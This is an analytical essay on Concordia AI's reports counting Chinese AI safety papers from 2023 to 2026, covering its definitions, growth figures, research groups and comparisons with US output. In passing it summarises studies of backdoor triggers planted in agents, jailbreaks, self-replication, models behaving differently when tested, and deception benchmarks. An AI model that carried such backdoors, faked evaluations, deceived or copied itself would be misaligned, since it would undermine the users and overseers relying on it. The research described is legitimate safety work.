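# Counting papers to gauge China's AI safety research capacity: Concordia AI's reports

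## How Concordia AI counts Chinese safety papers

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. Since October 2023 it has published the English-language report series "State of AI Safety in China", which covers regulation, diplomacy, company practice, expert opinion and technical research. For the technical research, Concordia keeps a database of papers and uses it to count how many papers on the safety of advanced AI come out of China each month and to identify the research groups that keep writing them.

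Concordia AI published the first report on 23 October 2023, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #4*. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, shared the report with other attendees at the British government's AI Safety Summit soon afterwards. The report listed 13 research groups but did not count papers. Its summary described a surge in preprints (papers that researchers post publicly before peer review) without giving a number. Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) provided the count in May 2024 in *The State of AI Safety in China*, using a dataset that begins in April 2023. The 2023 figures that people now quote come from that dataset, not from the 2023 report.

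Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of 2024, extended the dataset to mid-December. A 2025 edition followed. The latest edition covers July 2025 to June 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter announced it on 14 July 2026, together with an interactive companion website where readers can browse the papers and the groups.

People outside China want a count of Chinese safety papers mostly because Americans keep arguing about whether China cares about AI safety. When someone proposes a safety rule, someone else answers that China does not care about safety and will never slow down. Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Nathan Goes to China* calls this the "but China" endpoint. The people building the technology have the same question. A Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026, and Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group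 Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, reports that American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks. Outsiders can at least read the papers, which are public, unlike what happens inside a company.

Concordia has an interest in the growth of the research it counts. One of its three areas of work is building up technical safety research in China, and it organised a fellowship programme for that purpose. This is no reason to think the count is wrong. Concordia describes itself as independent, with no government or political funding. It also discloses consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, though none with a connection to the 2024 report.

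### Safety, security and one Chinese phrase

Counting safety papers requires a definition of safety, which is harder to settle in Chinese because the phrase 人工智能安全 covers two concepts that English separates. Zhou, Ng and Tse use "AI safety" to mean protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI, such as accidents and misuse, and "AI security" to mean preventing attacks on the AI systems themselves. The Chinese phrase can mean either or both. Where the context doesn't make the meaning clear, they write "AI safety/security".

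Official translators have also been inconsistent. When the Communist Party's Central Committee called for AI oversight systems in July 2024, the official English version used "safety" where translations of some earlier documents had used "security", as Concordia AI points out in its review of that year. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) documents in detail how the phrase also covers control of political content in Chinese technical standards.

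Concordia's reports are about safety, and they leave out a good deal that a Chinese engineer would file under 人工智能安全:

- data security;
- the cybersecurity of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model;
- the physical security of the buildings where companies develop AI;
- lethal autonomous weapons, because the reports keep to non-military risks.

Concordia AI counts papers on topics that belong to both fields, such as "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) and criminals' use of models to carry out cyberattacks. It does not count papers on how to stop a thief from copying a model.

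### Whose papers, and about which models

The database includes preprints as well as published papers. Zhou, Ng and Tse thank a network of affiliates and collaborators for helping to curate it, so human judgement plays a large part in which papers are included. Their slides list no search terms, but they refer readers to the database's "Guide" tab for the full procedure.

Concordia counts a paper only if it has a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors". It does not define "substantial" in its slides or specify whether "Chinese" refers to the author's nationality, employer or location. The groups it features suggest that it applies this criterion broadly. They include Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory of an American company. They also include the Responsible AI team of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, even though researchers based in the United States did the relevant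 work. Another featured paper, on the risks of using AI agents in science, came from an international team that included a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

The review of 2024 instead describes the papers as "by Chinese institutions". This seems to be shorthand rather than a new rule, because the review uses the May 2024 list of groups as its baseline without revising it and refers readers to the same guide. Taken literally, the new wording would make it unclear whether papers from Microsoft Research Asia count.

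The most important restriction is that a paper must study frontier AI, by which Concordia means highly capable general-purpose models plus narrow systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. The 2024 edition gives GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as examples of frontier AI. It excludes GPT-3 as "sub-frontier", and it excludes AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as low-risk narrow systems.

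This is a fairly generous definition of the frontier. Llama 2 was a free download that a university laboratory could run on its own machines, and in May 2024 it was already well behind the best models. If Concordia has not changed the threshold, nearly any chatbot a researcher would use in 2026 meets it, and a larger share of papers qualifies each year.

Zhou, Ng and Tse restricted the dataset so that it would be clearly defined and they could have high confidence in it. They acknowledge that this excludes many safety papers on smaller models.

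### Six headings

Concordia then sorts each paper by subject. Its categories draw on several papers by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, and on his textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. Because the categories come from the American field, they make Chinese work easier to compare with American work but may obscure how it differs.

| Heading | What it covers | Work that the May 2024 edition features |
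|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Controlling what AI systems tend to do, so that their actions benefit society | Methods for making a trained model forget material ("unlearning"), from ByteDance and Fudan University |
| Robustness | Resilience to outside disturbance | Attacks through images on GPT-4V and Google's Bard, from Tsinghua University and the company RealAI |
| Systemic safety | Wider risks such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes; also watermarks | A test of whether models assist misuse of chemistry, from Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China |
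| Monitoring (evaluations) | Detecting hazardous abilities as they emerge | Tests for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness", from Tianjin University |
| Monitoring (interpretability) | Explaining what goes on inside a model | Reading off a model's representation of beliefs from its internal activity, from Peking University |
| Monitoring (other) | Hidden triggers ("trojans") and calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy | None |

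The categories overlap. A trojan is much the same as a backdoor, in which an attacker plants a trigger in a model and the model misbehaves when the trigger appears in its input. By the definitions, then, a paper on backdoors should go under "monitoring (other)". Yet the 2024 edition puts a study of backdoor attacks on AI agents, by Peking University and Tencent's WeChat AI team, under robustness. Shanghai AI Lab's FLAMES, a set of questions that tests whether models respect values such as harmony, is under evaluations, though it would fit equally well under alignment. These choices don't change the total, but they may account for a difference of a few points between two categories.

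### Anchor authors and key groups

The total number of papers does not show whether they come from safety specialists or from people who wrote only one, so Concordia looks at the end of the author list. In computer science, the student who did most of the work usually comes first and the professor who supervised it comes last. Zhou, Ng and Tse collect the final two or three names on every paper, the "anchor" authors, reasoning that these people probably guided the research. They count a group as a "key research group" if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on at least three papers in the dataset.

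Concordia counted 11 groups this way in May 2024, two fewer than in its October 2023 report. The number fell because Concordia applied a stricter test, not because the field shrank. It removed five groups for lack of recent relevant papers, merged two at Tsinghua because Professor Huang Minlie led the work at both, and added four new ones.

By December 2024 the list had grown to 24 groups. The May edition required three papers "over the past year", and its dataset covered only about a year anyway. The December review gives no time limit for the three papers, and its dataset covered about 20 months. If Concordia counted papers from the whole period, groups had over half a year longer to reach three, which would by itself explain some of the doubling.

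The 2026 edition identifies 28 key groups, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). That is only four more than at the end of 2024, although the monthly number of papers had at least doubled. If the threshold for inclusion had stayed the same, one would expect well over 28 groups. Concordia may have raised the threshold or shortened the period over which it counts papers. The extra papers may also have come mostly from groups already on the list, or from many new groups with one or two papers each. The names of the measures have stayed the same throughout, but it would be unwise to treat 11, 24 and 28 as a consistent series.

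A count gives a landmark paper and a poor one the same weight, so Zhou, Ng and Tse used the anchor authors' records as a proxy for quality. They checked for self-reported best-paper awards and nominations at nine leading machine-learning conferences. They also checked a list, compiled by Stanford University researchers from citation data, of the top 200,000 scientists in the world and the top 2% in each subfield. Six of the 11 groups had an anchor author with an award or nomination, seven had one on the Stanford list, and eight met at least one of these criteria. The report concludes from this that the groups' future safety research is likely to be of high quality.

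Concordia AI calls both measures incomplete and lagging, but standard in the field. The citation data stop at the end of 2022 and the paper dataset starts in April 2023, so no paper in the count could have helped anyone get onto the Stanford list. The awards can date from any point in a researcher's career and need not relate to safety. Both measures reflect the standing of the supervisors. This is somewhat useful for predicting the quality of their research, since good researchers tend to keep doing good work, but it doesn't assess the papers themselves.

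### One paper through the rule

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the safety of seven American and Chinese models, some of which work with text and some with images. This preprint should be counted under the 2024 rule. Its subject is safety, not the protection of weights or data. The first author, Xingjun Ma, and the last, Yu-Gang Jiang, both work at Fudan University in Shanghai. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are far above Concordia's threshold of GPT-3.5.

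Concordia AI would most likely put the paper by Ma and Wang's team under monitoring (evaluations), where the 2024 edition put SALAD-Bench, a Shanghai AI Lab test with questions on biological harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. The paper could arguably also go under robustness, to the extent that the team tried to break the models' safeguards.

The paper has 21 authors, and the last three are Zuxuan Wu, Bo Li and Jiang. Li and Jiang are anchor authors whether Concordia takes the last two names or the last three, but Wu is one only if it takes three. Ma, the first author, gets no credit towards a key group. If Jiang holds the same place on two other papers in the dataset, his group qualifies as a key group.

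If the same 21 people had put the same questions to GPT-3, or to a small model that fits on a single graphics card, the paper would not have counted toward the total, any heading or anyone's tally. This would be true even if the method were identical and the findings just as useful.

This hardly matters for evaluations, because testing a big commercial model takes little more than an account and a budget for queries. Interpretability researchers, however, explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, which companies such as OpenAI and Google do not release for their best models. Those workings are also far easier to trace in a small model. For both reasons, much of the field chooses to work on small models. Zhou, Ng and Tse say this partly explains why interpretability made up a much smaller share of their papers than the other directions did. Concordia's own 2023 report found that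 several Chinese researchers had explored interpretability extensively, particularly in computer vision. Most of that work would not meet a criterion built around large language models.

The review of 2024 found that interpretability papers had grown in both number and share, with studies of "safety neurons" and of the model layers that matter most for safety. More Chinese researchers may have taken up the subject, or those already studying it may have moved to models large enough for Concordia to count their papers.

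## What the counts showed from 2023 to 2026

Concordia counted about seven papers a month in 2023, 18 a month in 2024 and 57 in April 2026. The 2023 and 2024 figures are averages over many months, but the April 2026 figure, which EconoTimes took from the 2026 edition of Concordia's report, is the total for a single month. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the Cognitive Revolution podcast, gave a similar range for mid-2026 after looking through Concordia's website.

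| Period | Papers a month | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About April to October 2023 | 6 | Seven-month average | *The State of AI Safety in China* |
| About November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 | Six-month average | *The State of AI Safety in China* |
| April to December 2023 | About 7 | Average | Concordia AI, review of 2024 |
| January to mid-December 2024 | 18 | Average | Concordia AI, review of 2024 |
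| June 2025 | About 36 | Single month | EconoTimes |
| April 2026 | 57 | Single month | EconoTimes |
| Mid-2026 | 50 to 60 | Rough range | Cognitive Revolution |

### Do the figures fit together?

Concordia updates its database between editions, so its counts for older months could have changed. The periods in the first four rows overlap, which allows a rough check. Six papers a month from April to October 2023 makes about 42, and seven a month from April to December makes about 63. That leaves about 21 for November and December, or about ten a month. If the six months from November averaged nearly 15, then January to April 2024 averaged about 17, close to the 18 Concordia later gave for all of 2024. This arithmetic gives no sign of large revisions, but it can't rule out small ones because Concordia rounds its averages.

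The later figures have no such overlap. If Concordia has become better at finding papers since 2024, that accounts for part of the rise. Anyone can test this by counting the 2024 papers in the current database on the companion website and checking whether they still come to about 18 a month.

Estimates of growth depend on the starting point. Labenz described Chinese output in 2023 as "literally just a couple papers a month" and said it had since grown more than tenfold. Concordia's averages put 2023 output at six or seven papers a month, which makes the increase to April 2026 about eightfold. Labenz may have been describing the first few months of 2023, or speaking loosely.

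Monthly totals also fluctuate. If papers appeared independently of one another at a steady rate of 18 a month, a month's total would typically differ from 18 by about four, so a month with 36 papers would be very unlikely. The rise from 36 to 57 is weaker evidence of growth. Two months with totals of that size could easily differ by about ten even if the underlying rate had stayed the same. The actual difference is 21, so there was probably some real growth, but its size is uncertain. Papers also cluster more than this model assumes, because researchers tend to post preprints around the deadlines of big conferences.

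April's count of 57 may also not be the normal level for 2026. The 2026 edition covers the period to June, so April may have been the highest month in it or just the last month with complete data. Labenz's range of 50 to 60 makes it less likely that April was unusual, unless he was looking at the same month.

### The levelling-off that Concordia suggested

In its review of 2024, Concordia AI said the publication rate had been steady all year and suggested that interest might have levelled off after rising sharply in the two years following ChatGPT's release. This was a fair reading of the data at the time. If the rate was already about 17 papers a month in early 2024 and averaged 18 over the year, nearly all the growth from 2023 to 2024 had happened by January.

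The plateau had ended by June 2025, when the total was double the 2024 average. The total for April 2026 was more than triple that average. Even if April 2026 was an unusually good month, these figures make it unlikely that interest had stopped growing at the end of 2024.

In the same review, Concordia predicted that Chinese researchers would probably keep up their 2024 pace in 2025, but might speed up if AI for science, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) or "embodied AI" (AI that controls robots and other machines) attracted more attention. Chinese researchers later published safety papers in all three areas. We would need a breakdown by subject for each year to tell whether those papers account for much of the increase.

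If output was flat through 2024, the doubling took about six months. A change in Concordia's search methods could explain growth that fast, but a more ordinary explanation is the release of R1 in January 2025 by the Hangzhou company DeepSeek. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek let anyone download it, so university researchers suddenly had a strong new type of model to attack and repair. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, a newsletter issue from 2025, describes one paper that found reasoning models that also handle images were more vulnerable to unsafe requests and jailbreaks.

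Growth looks slower in percentage terms. Monthly output grew by a factor of about 2.6 from the 2023 average to the 2024 average, 2 from there to June 2025, and 1.6 over the next ten months. But the number of papers added each time rose, from 11 to 18 to 21 a month, so the slower percentage growth seems to reflect the larger base. The intervals are all roughly ten to twelve months, which makes the comparison reasonable, though the last two steps rest on single months.

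### What the papers were about

Alignment was the most common subject in the May 2024 edition, and robustness was also common. They remained the main subjects through the end of 2024. Interpretability grew in 2024 but was still a small part of the total. Concordia AI also counted 17 papers from 2024 with "agent" in the title, or about 8% of the year's output at 18 papers a month. The true share of work on agents was probably higher, since a paper can study agents without using the word in its title.

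The research within these categories also changed. Much of the earlier alignment work refined reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model to give answers that people rate highly. By May 2024 researchers were also studying how to align several AI systems that work together, and how to make a model forget dangerous material. Two papers later that year dealt with malicious fine-tuning, which means retraining a model to remove its safeguards. *The State of AI Safety in China* describes more attention to power-seeking and to chemical and biological misuse in evaluations, which had earlier concentrated on toxic language, bias and forbidden content.

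One of the papers Concordia counts is a study of backdoors by Peking University and WeChat AI. The researchers planted several kinds of hidden trigger in agents built on language models. The attacks had substantial success against agents that shop on the web and agents that operate software tools. This was a practical question to study early because an agent that buys things can do damage that a chatbot can't.

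Another team at Peking University studied the internal activity of language models as the models processed information about what someone believed. The team could read those beliefs from the activity with a linear decoder, about the simplest kind available. They took this as a sign that the models have some "theory of mind", the ability to keep track of what others believe. The result shows that the information is present in the models, but decoding alone can't show whether they use it as a person would.

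Labenz picked out a more recent pair of papers about robots. *When Alignment Fails*, from November 2025, attacked models that take in images and instructions and produce a robot's movements, and found several ways to make them fail by altering the input. *STRONG-VLA*, from the same group in April 2026, offers a partial remedy. It first trained a model to withstand altered inputs and then trained it on its tasks, and much of the resistance survived the second stage. Labenz thought the emphasis on robots was slightly more Chinese than the rest of his sample, but he could easily imagine American groups doing the same work.

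Concordia AI's newsletters suggest that the papers' subjects continued to broaden. *AI Safety in China #23* featured papers on safer protein models and on measuring the risk that agents copy themselves. In 2026, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covered papers on agent security, interpretability and AI for science. The editors choose papers they find interesting, so their selections are evidence that the work exists but a poor guide to how common it is.

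### How many groups, and where

The number of key research groups has changed less steadily than the number of papers. In October 2025, Brian Tse gave a figure from that year's edition in *Chinese AI*, an earlier episode of Labenz's podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that Concordia had documented around 31 groups and that the top five cities were Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong. In May 2024, the groups were mainly in Beijing and Shanghai.

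| Edition | Groups | Universities and companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 13 | No breakdown | *The State of AI Safety in China* |
| May 2024 | 11 | Mostly universities; two company laboratories | *The State of AI Safety in China*; Concordia AI |
| December 2024 (annual review) | 24 | Five company laboratories; universities supplied most of the new groups | Concordia AI |
| 2025 | About 31 | No breakdown | The Cognitive Revolution |
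| 2026 | 28 | 20 at universities | EconoTimes |

Company laboratories were two of the 11 groups in May 2024 and five of the 24 in December, so their share hardly changed. In 2026 eight groups were outside universities. One is presumably Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, which would leave at most seven in companies. EconoTimes reports that Shanghai AI Lab co-authored roughly one in ten of the papers. If that share held in April 2026, the lab co-authored five or six of that month's 57 papers, nearly as many as all of China produced in an average month of 2023.

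Concordia thought the increase from 11 groups to 24 might mean that more Chinese researchers were making frontier AI safety their main focus, because monthly output was steady over the same period. That inference is weak if the longer dataset gave groups more time to reach the three papers needed to be listed. A professor who guides one counted paper every five months would have two after 13 months, the length of the first dataset, and the group would miss the list. After 20 months at the same rate, the professor would have four and the group would be on it.

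Based on the monthly averages, the dataset grew from about 130 papers in May 2024 to about 270 in December. The number of groups also doubled.

Concordia may instead have kept the May edition's one-year limit. In that case, the longer dataset would not have raised the number of groups, but the growth in papers still would have. About 125 papers appeared in the year before the May edition, which included six months at the low 2023 rate, and about 210 appeared in the year to mid-December. An increase of two-thirds in papers would be expected to produce perhaps 18 or 19 groups. The remaining five or six could reflect researchers who had become more committed to safety, but that is a much smaller change than a doubling.

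The fall from about 31 groups in 2025 to 28 in 2026 is harder to explain, because the monthly number of papers rose over the same period. If Concordia counted every paper since April 2023 and kept the threshold at three, a group that had qualified once would stay qualified, and the total could fall only if Concordia merged groups or removed papers. Tse's figure loosely covered groups that had "published a few papers", and he may not have meant exactly the same list. If he did, Concordia has probably made the test stricter. Counting only the past year's papers might not explain the fall by itself. At even 40 papers a month, there would have been about 480 in the year to June 2026, more than twice as many as in the year to December 2024, when 24 groups qualified.

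## The view that the counts show growing research capacity

People who read the counts as a sign of capacity argue that China has more researchers and groups able to do safety work than it had in 2023, and that their research is good enough to matter. This view doesn't depend on Chinese companies using the research.

Concordia's version of the argument focuses on researchers. In May 2024, *The State of AI Safety in China* said that the relevance and quality of the research had risen substantially, and pointed to the research supervisors' prizes and citation records. It also said, based on Concordia's data, that more groups were taking an interest in safety. Concordia's later lists of key groups were longer, though perhaps only because the criteria for inclusion had changed.

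*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), published in August 2024, listed the growing number of papers alongside public statements and government documents as evidence that China was treating AI safety as an increasingly urgent concern. Matt Sheehan studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. His claim is about attitudes, and papers are weaker evidence for attitudes than for capacity. His best example from the research literature is a single 2021 paper on the risk that a self-improving AI would end in catastrophe. Wen Gao, who co-wrote it, directs a major laboratory and has briefed the Politburo on AI. Senior scientists have more say in Chinese policy than in American policy, so one paper by Gao may matter more than a month's worth by other people.

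Sheehan also said that a Chinese counterpart to the British and American governments' AI safety institutes, which were set up to test advanced models, would persuade him more than papers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as such a counterpart, launched in February 2025. Sheehan's reading of the trend held up, though one case isn't enough to show that papers predict institutions.

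In his Cognitive Revolution episode on China, Nathan Labenz read out a selection of the papers' titles and said he could find an American counterpart for basically every one. A Chinese paper from December 2024 reported that AI systems could copy themselves, a subject Palisade Research in the United States also works on. *Evaluation Faking*, from May 2025, studied whether models behave differently when they are being tested, which Anthropic has also studied. *DeceptionBench*, from October 2025, resembles the work of Apollo Research, a group known for studying deception by AI models. *R²AI*, whose last author directs Shanghai AI Lab, cites a Western research agenda called "guaranteed safe AI" in its opening paragraph.

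Labenz picked these titles for a podcast, so they are not a random sample. They show that Chinese researchers follow the Western literature closely and can run studies of the same kind, but not that the results are as good or that the ideas started in China. Sheehan likewise noted that Chinese papers often built on safety work from Western universities.

Labenz was most surprised by a talk he saw in Shanghai in July 2026. The speakers proposed confining a model's hazardous knowledge to certain parts of the network, so that a developer could switch those parts off or remove them. Anthropic and the company AE Studio published a very similar method the same month. The podcast's staff searched in English and Chinese for a paper behind the talk and found none. If there is no paper, Concordia can't count the work, so its count probably misses some of the capacity it is supposed to measure.

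Labenz also went to the opening of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The hub plans to send its students to similar centres abroad and to host foreign researchers. Its organisers said neither the government nor the university funded it. Training places like these are more direct evidence of capacity than papers, but in July 2026 they were still only planned.

CMLKevin and Sun (2026), who run what they call one of the largest AI safety communities in China, write in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that safety talent and resources are "sorely lacking", particularly for companies while they are training models. Employees of AI companies often take their courses, so the two are in a position to know, but they are also asking for donations, which gives them a reason to stress the need. The growth and the shortage could easily both be real. Research capacity can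 grow eightfold from almost nothing and still be small, and most of the growth has been in universities, while the shortage CMLKevin and Sun describe is mainly in companies.

### Everyone is publishing more

Some of the growth in Concordia's count may reflect researchers everywhere posting more papers, partly because AI now helps to write them. In October 2026, arXiv, the server where researchers in this field usually post preprints, reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years. Concordia's count rose from an average of 18 papers a month in 2024 to 57 in April 2026, or about 3.2 times as many. Dividing by two to account for arXiv's growth leaves a rise of about 60% in under two years.

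This is a rough sum, and some of its weaknesses matter more than others:

- **One month against an average.** With Labenz's range of 50 to 60 papers in place of April's 57, the answer is between 1.4 and 1.7.
- **Periods that don't match.** The middle of 2024 to April 2026 is about 22 months, and arXiv's doubling took 24 months and ended five months later. If arXiv grew steadily, the corrected figure is about 1.7, so this hardly matters.
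- **All fields against one.** ArXiv also takes physics, mathematics and much else. If AI papers alone had tripled, almost nothing would be left of the extra growth in Chinese safety papers.

The last of these could defeat the argument, but the available figures for Chinese AI research don't settle whether it does. Digital Watch's *Report shows China outpacing the US and EU in AI research* cites an estimate by the analytics firm Clarivate that China's output of AI papers tripled between 2015 and 2024, or grew about 13% a year. At that rate, Chinese AI research would have grown by only a quarter over the 22 months, and safety papers would have outgrown it by a factor of about 2.5. But Clarivate's figures stop in 2024, before most of arXiv's doubling, and the growth rate has probably risen since.

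The adjustment also doesn't touch the earlier jump from 2023 to 2024, which was over before the two years in question began.

A full adjustment may not be right. If the same people are writing more papers because AI drafts them, capacity hasn't grown much and the adjustment should remove the extra papers. But if Chinese universities have hired more AI researchers and some of them work on safety, China has more safety researchers, even if every other branch of AI grew just as fast. The arXiv figure doesn't separate these two kinds of growth. A better test would be to count the distinct first authors in Concordia's database each year. If that number has risen as fast as the number of papers, the growth comes from having more researchers.

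### China next to the United States

Whether 57 papers a month is a lot depends on what other countries produce. Labenz put the figure for the United States, or the English-speaking world, at between 50 and a few hundred a month. He got this estimate from chatbots, whose answers included the caveat that the figure depended on what he wanted to count. On that estimate, China's output could be anywhere from level with that of the United States to several times smaller, so the estimate does little more than rule out a hundredfold gap.

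The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has done this properly, though for a much wider field. It counted 11,829 AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation and 6,772 with at least one at a Chinese organisation. Articles with authors in both countries count towards both totals. Chinese output grew by 365% over the period and American output by 66%.

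Those growth rates imply that the gap had nearly closed by 2024. If each country had grown at a steady pace, China would have published about 2,100 of these articles that year and the United States about 2,500. Real growth is never that steady, so this is only a guess at the size of the gap. But the growth rates differ enough that China must have been much closer to the United States in 2024 than it was in the six-year totals.

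ETO published earlier versions of the same count in *The state of global AI safety research*, which covered 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covered 2018 to 2023. Top-cited articles are the 10% with the most citations in each publication year.

| Years covered | US share of articles | Chinese share of articles | US share of top-cited articles | Chinese share of top-cited articles |
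|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

The columns are not a reliable trend, because ETO must have changed its data or its methods between the second and third versions. China probably did not stand still, and the United States probably did not collapse, as the columns suggest. The second version found about 45,000 articles, of which 30%, or about 13,500, were American. The third found fewer than 12,000 American articles, although it dropped an early year and added a later one while American output was growing. The ratio between the countries may be more reliable, provided the changes affected both alike. For every 100 American articles there were 30 Chinese ones in the first version, 40 in the second and 57 in the third.

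ETO's figures are not directly comparable with Concordia's. ETO's Chinese total averages 94 articles a month over six years, five times Concordia's average for 2024, because ETO uses a "very broad definition" that takes in security and related concerns. It also includes work on models of any size, most of which Concordia would reject. The methods also differ. ETO's staff labeled articles by hand and revised the definition over several rounds, and ETO then trained a classifier to reproduce their labels. The classifier sometimes lets in articles that don't belong. ETO leaves out articles without an English title and abstract, which probably lowers China's count more than the United States'.

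Counts of AI papers can vary greatly with the definition used. The same Digital Watch article gives one firm's count of 60,000 worldwide in 2024 and another firm's count of nearly 900,000 for China alone.

ETO's *Documentation* describes a public dataset that marks whether each work in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly publications, concerns AI safety and whether it concerns large language models. Counting the works with both marks by country and month would allow a fairer comparison, because it would apply something close to Concordia's rule to both China and the United States. The counts would still include some security research and work on small models, but equally for both countries.

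ETO also found that Chinese authors are less prominent in safety than in AI research generally. Digital Watch reports that China receives over 40% of the world's AI citations, while its share of top-cited safety articles in ETO's count is 16%. The measures and databases differ, but the gap is wide. It suggests that China's present efforts in safety are small relative to its AI research. Its potential capacity is larger, because it has a very large number of AI researchers who don't work on safety but could presumably learn to.

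### Are the papers any good?

A count gives a minor benchmark the same weight as a major discovery. Concordia responds by pointing to the supervisors' awards and citation rankings. Those make it unlikely that the papers are mostly junk, but they don't show whether the average paper got better or worse as the total tripled. A famous professor who puts their name on three times as many papers has less time for each.

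Citations of the papers themselves are better evidence, and ETO's citation figures are more favourable to China than the national totals. Of the Chinese safety articles from 2019 to 2024, 916 (13.5%) were in the most-cited tenth, close to the American share of 13.9% (1,643 articles). Tsinghua had 145 articles in that group, more than any other organisation, followed by Carnegie Mellon University with 126.

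Top-cited articles with an American author averaged 235 citations, compared with 172 for those with a Chinese author. Top-cited articles from Tsinghua averaged 163, and those from Carnegie Mellon averaged 366. China seems to produce many well-cited safety papers but fewer of the most cited ones.

Benchmarks can distort citation counts too. Anyone who tests a model on a benchmark cites it, so a convenient set of questions can collect more citations than a difficult result that few people can build on. Citations also take years to accumulate. ETO's data end in 2024, when Concordia was counting 18 papers a month, so we can't use them to judge the quality of the papers behind the later growth. Since ETO's definition is so broad, a good part of Tsinghua's lead may come from work that Concordia wouldn't count.

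There is little direct evidence that Western safety researchers use Chinese frontier work. The May 2024 edition gives one example, a paper on unlearning by ByteDance's Responsible AI team, which the Center for AI Safety listed among the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023. But that team's safety researchers worked in the United States. Evidence of Western influence on Chinese researchers is easy to find. At the Tsinghua launch, Labenz saw the logos of several Western safety organisations on Chinese researchers' slides, as prior work and inspiration. He also says that a big Chinese technology company has an AI agent that reads American discussion of AI safety and reports on it every day, while he could find no English-language coverage of the launch. Western inattention may therefore explain some of the imbalance, and it would reduce citations of Chinese papers whatever their quality.

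### Concordia picks the papers

Concordia chooses the papers by hand, and it wants the world to see China as a worthwhile partner on AI safety. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, told The Cognitive Revolution in October 2025 that its mission was to advance global AI safety and governance. He had also written a *Time* article headlined "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." The delegation that visited OpenAI in October 2026 came to discuss international cooperation, Maxwell reports. Concordia also works with some of the organisations it counts. It wrote a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI together with Shanghai AI Lab, which co-authored about a tenth of the papers in the 2026 edition.

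The counts could be too high even if everyone involved is honest. Someone has to decide whether a paper is really about safety, whether the Chinese contribution is substantial and whether the model is advanced enough, and a person who hopes to see the field grow may say yes a little more often.

Concordia replies that anyone can check its count, because it has published the list of papers and the procedure for choosing them. A critic can remove every doubtful paper and count again. To eliminate the growth relative to arXiv, the critic would have to reject 21 of the 57 papers from April 2026, more than a third, and none from 2024. That would leave 36, twice the 2024 average. It seems unlikely that a public list would have a bias that large in only one of the two years.

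Concordia has also published findings that an advocate might prefer to leave out. It cut five groups from its list in 2024, said later that year that interest might have levelled off, and runs a public risk monitor where Chinese models score worse on safety than OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

Still, no one outside Concordia seems to have published a recheck of its counts. Labenz and EconoTimes repeated Concordia's own figures. A recheck wouldn't be hard. Two people who know the field could search arXiv for safety papers with Chinese authors from one month of 2024 and one month of 2026, apply Concordia's written procedure without looking at its list, and then compare their results with the list. They would need a new search because reading Concordia's list could reveal papers that don't belong on it, but not papers that Concordia missed. If it missed more in 2024 than in 2026, the true growth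 is smaller than the published figures suggest.

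## The view that the counts say little about seriousness

A safety paper takes a university a few months of students' time and some computing, and the researchers get a publication in return. A company loses money if it delays a launch or makes its product worse at something customers want. On this view, spending, delays and changed products are the evidence of seriousness, and we can learn little about any of them from papers. Universities also write most of the papers while companies build the models, so a professor's findings may never affect what a company releases.

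Hardly anyone makes this argument about Concordia's counts themselves. EconoTimes comes closest, noting that the figures measure published research, not funding or full-time jobs. Most sceptics write about China's seriousness in general, though Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) do mention the research in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. They call Tsinghua a top producer of safety-related work but conclude that China has taken little substantive action on risks that could affect the whole world.

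Even if the papers are good and sincere, the sceptics are right if China would publish about as many of them without caring much about safety. That seems at least partly true, because China has a great many AI researchers who need to publish, and they can download strong models and attack them for free. If China cared a lot about safety, it would presumably publish more of these papers, but it's hard to say how many more.

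### What companies publish about their own models

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Results were available at or before launch for nine models. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. For the remaining 13, the developer apparently disclosed something, but not a result for that specific model.

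The percentage makes the companies look worse than they probably are. The total averages about 95 releases per company in under six years, and no company trains that many flagship models in that time. The list must include many small versions and updates, so a company that tested its best model thoroughly but skipped the minor ones would still have a low percentage. But 31 results is only three or four per company over the whole period, which is very few regardless of how many models each company released.

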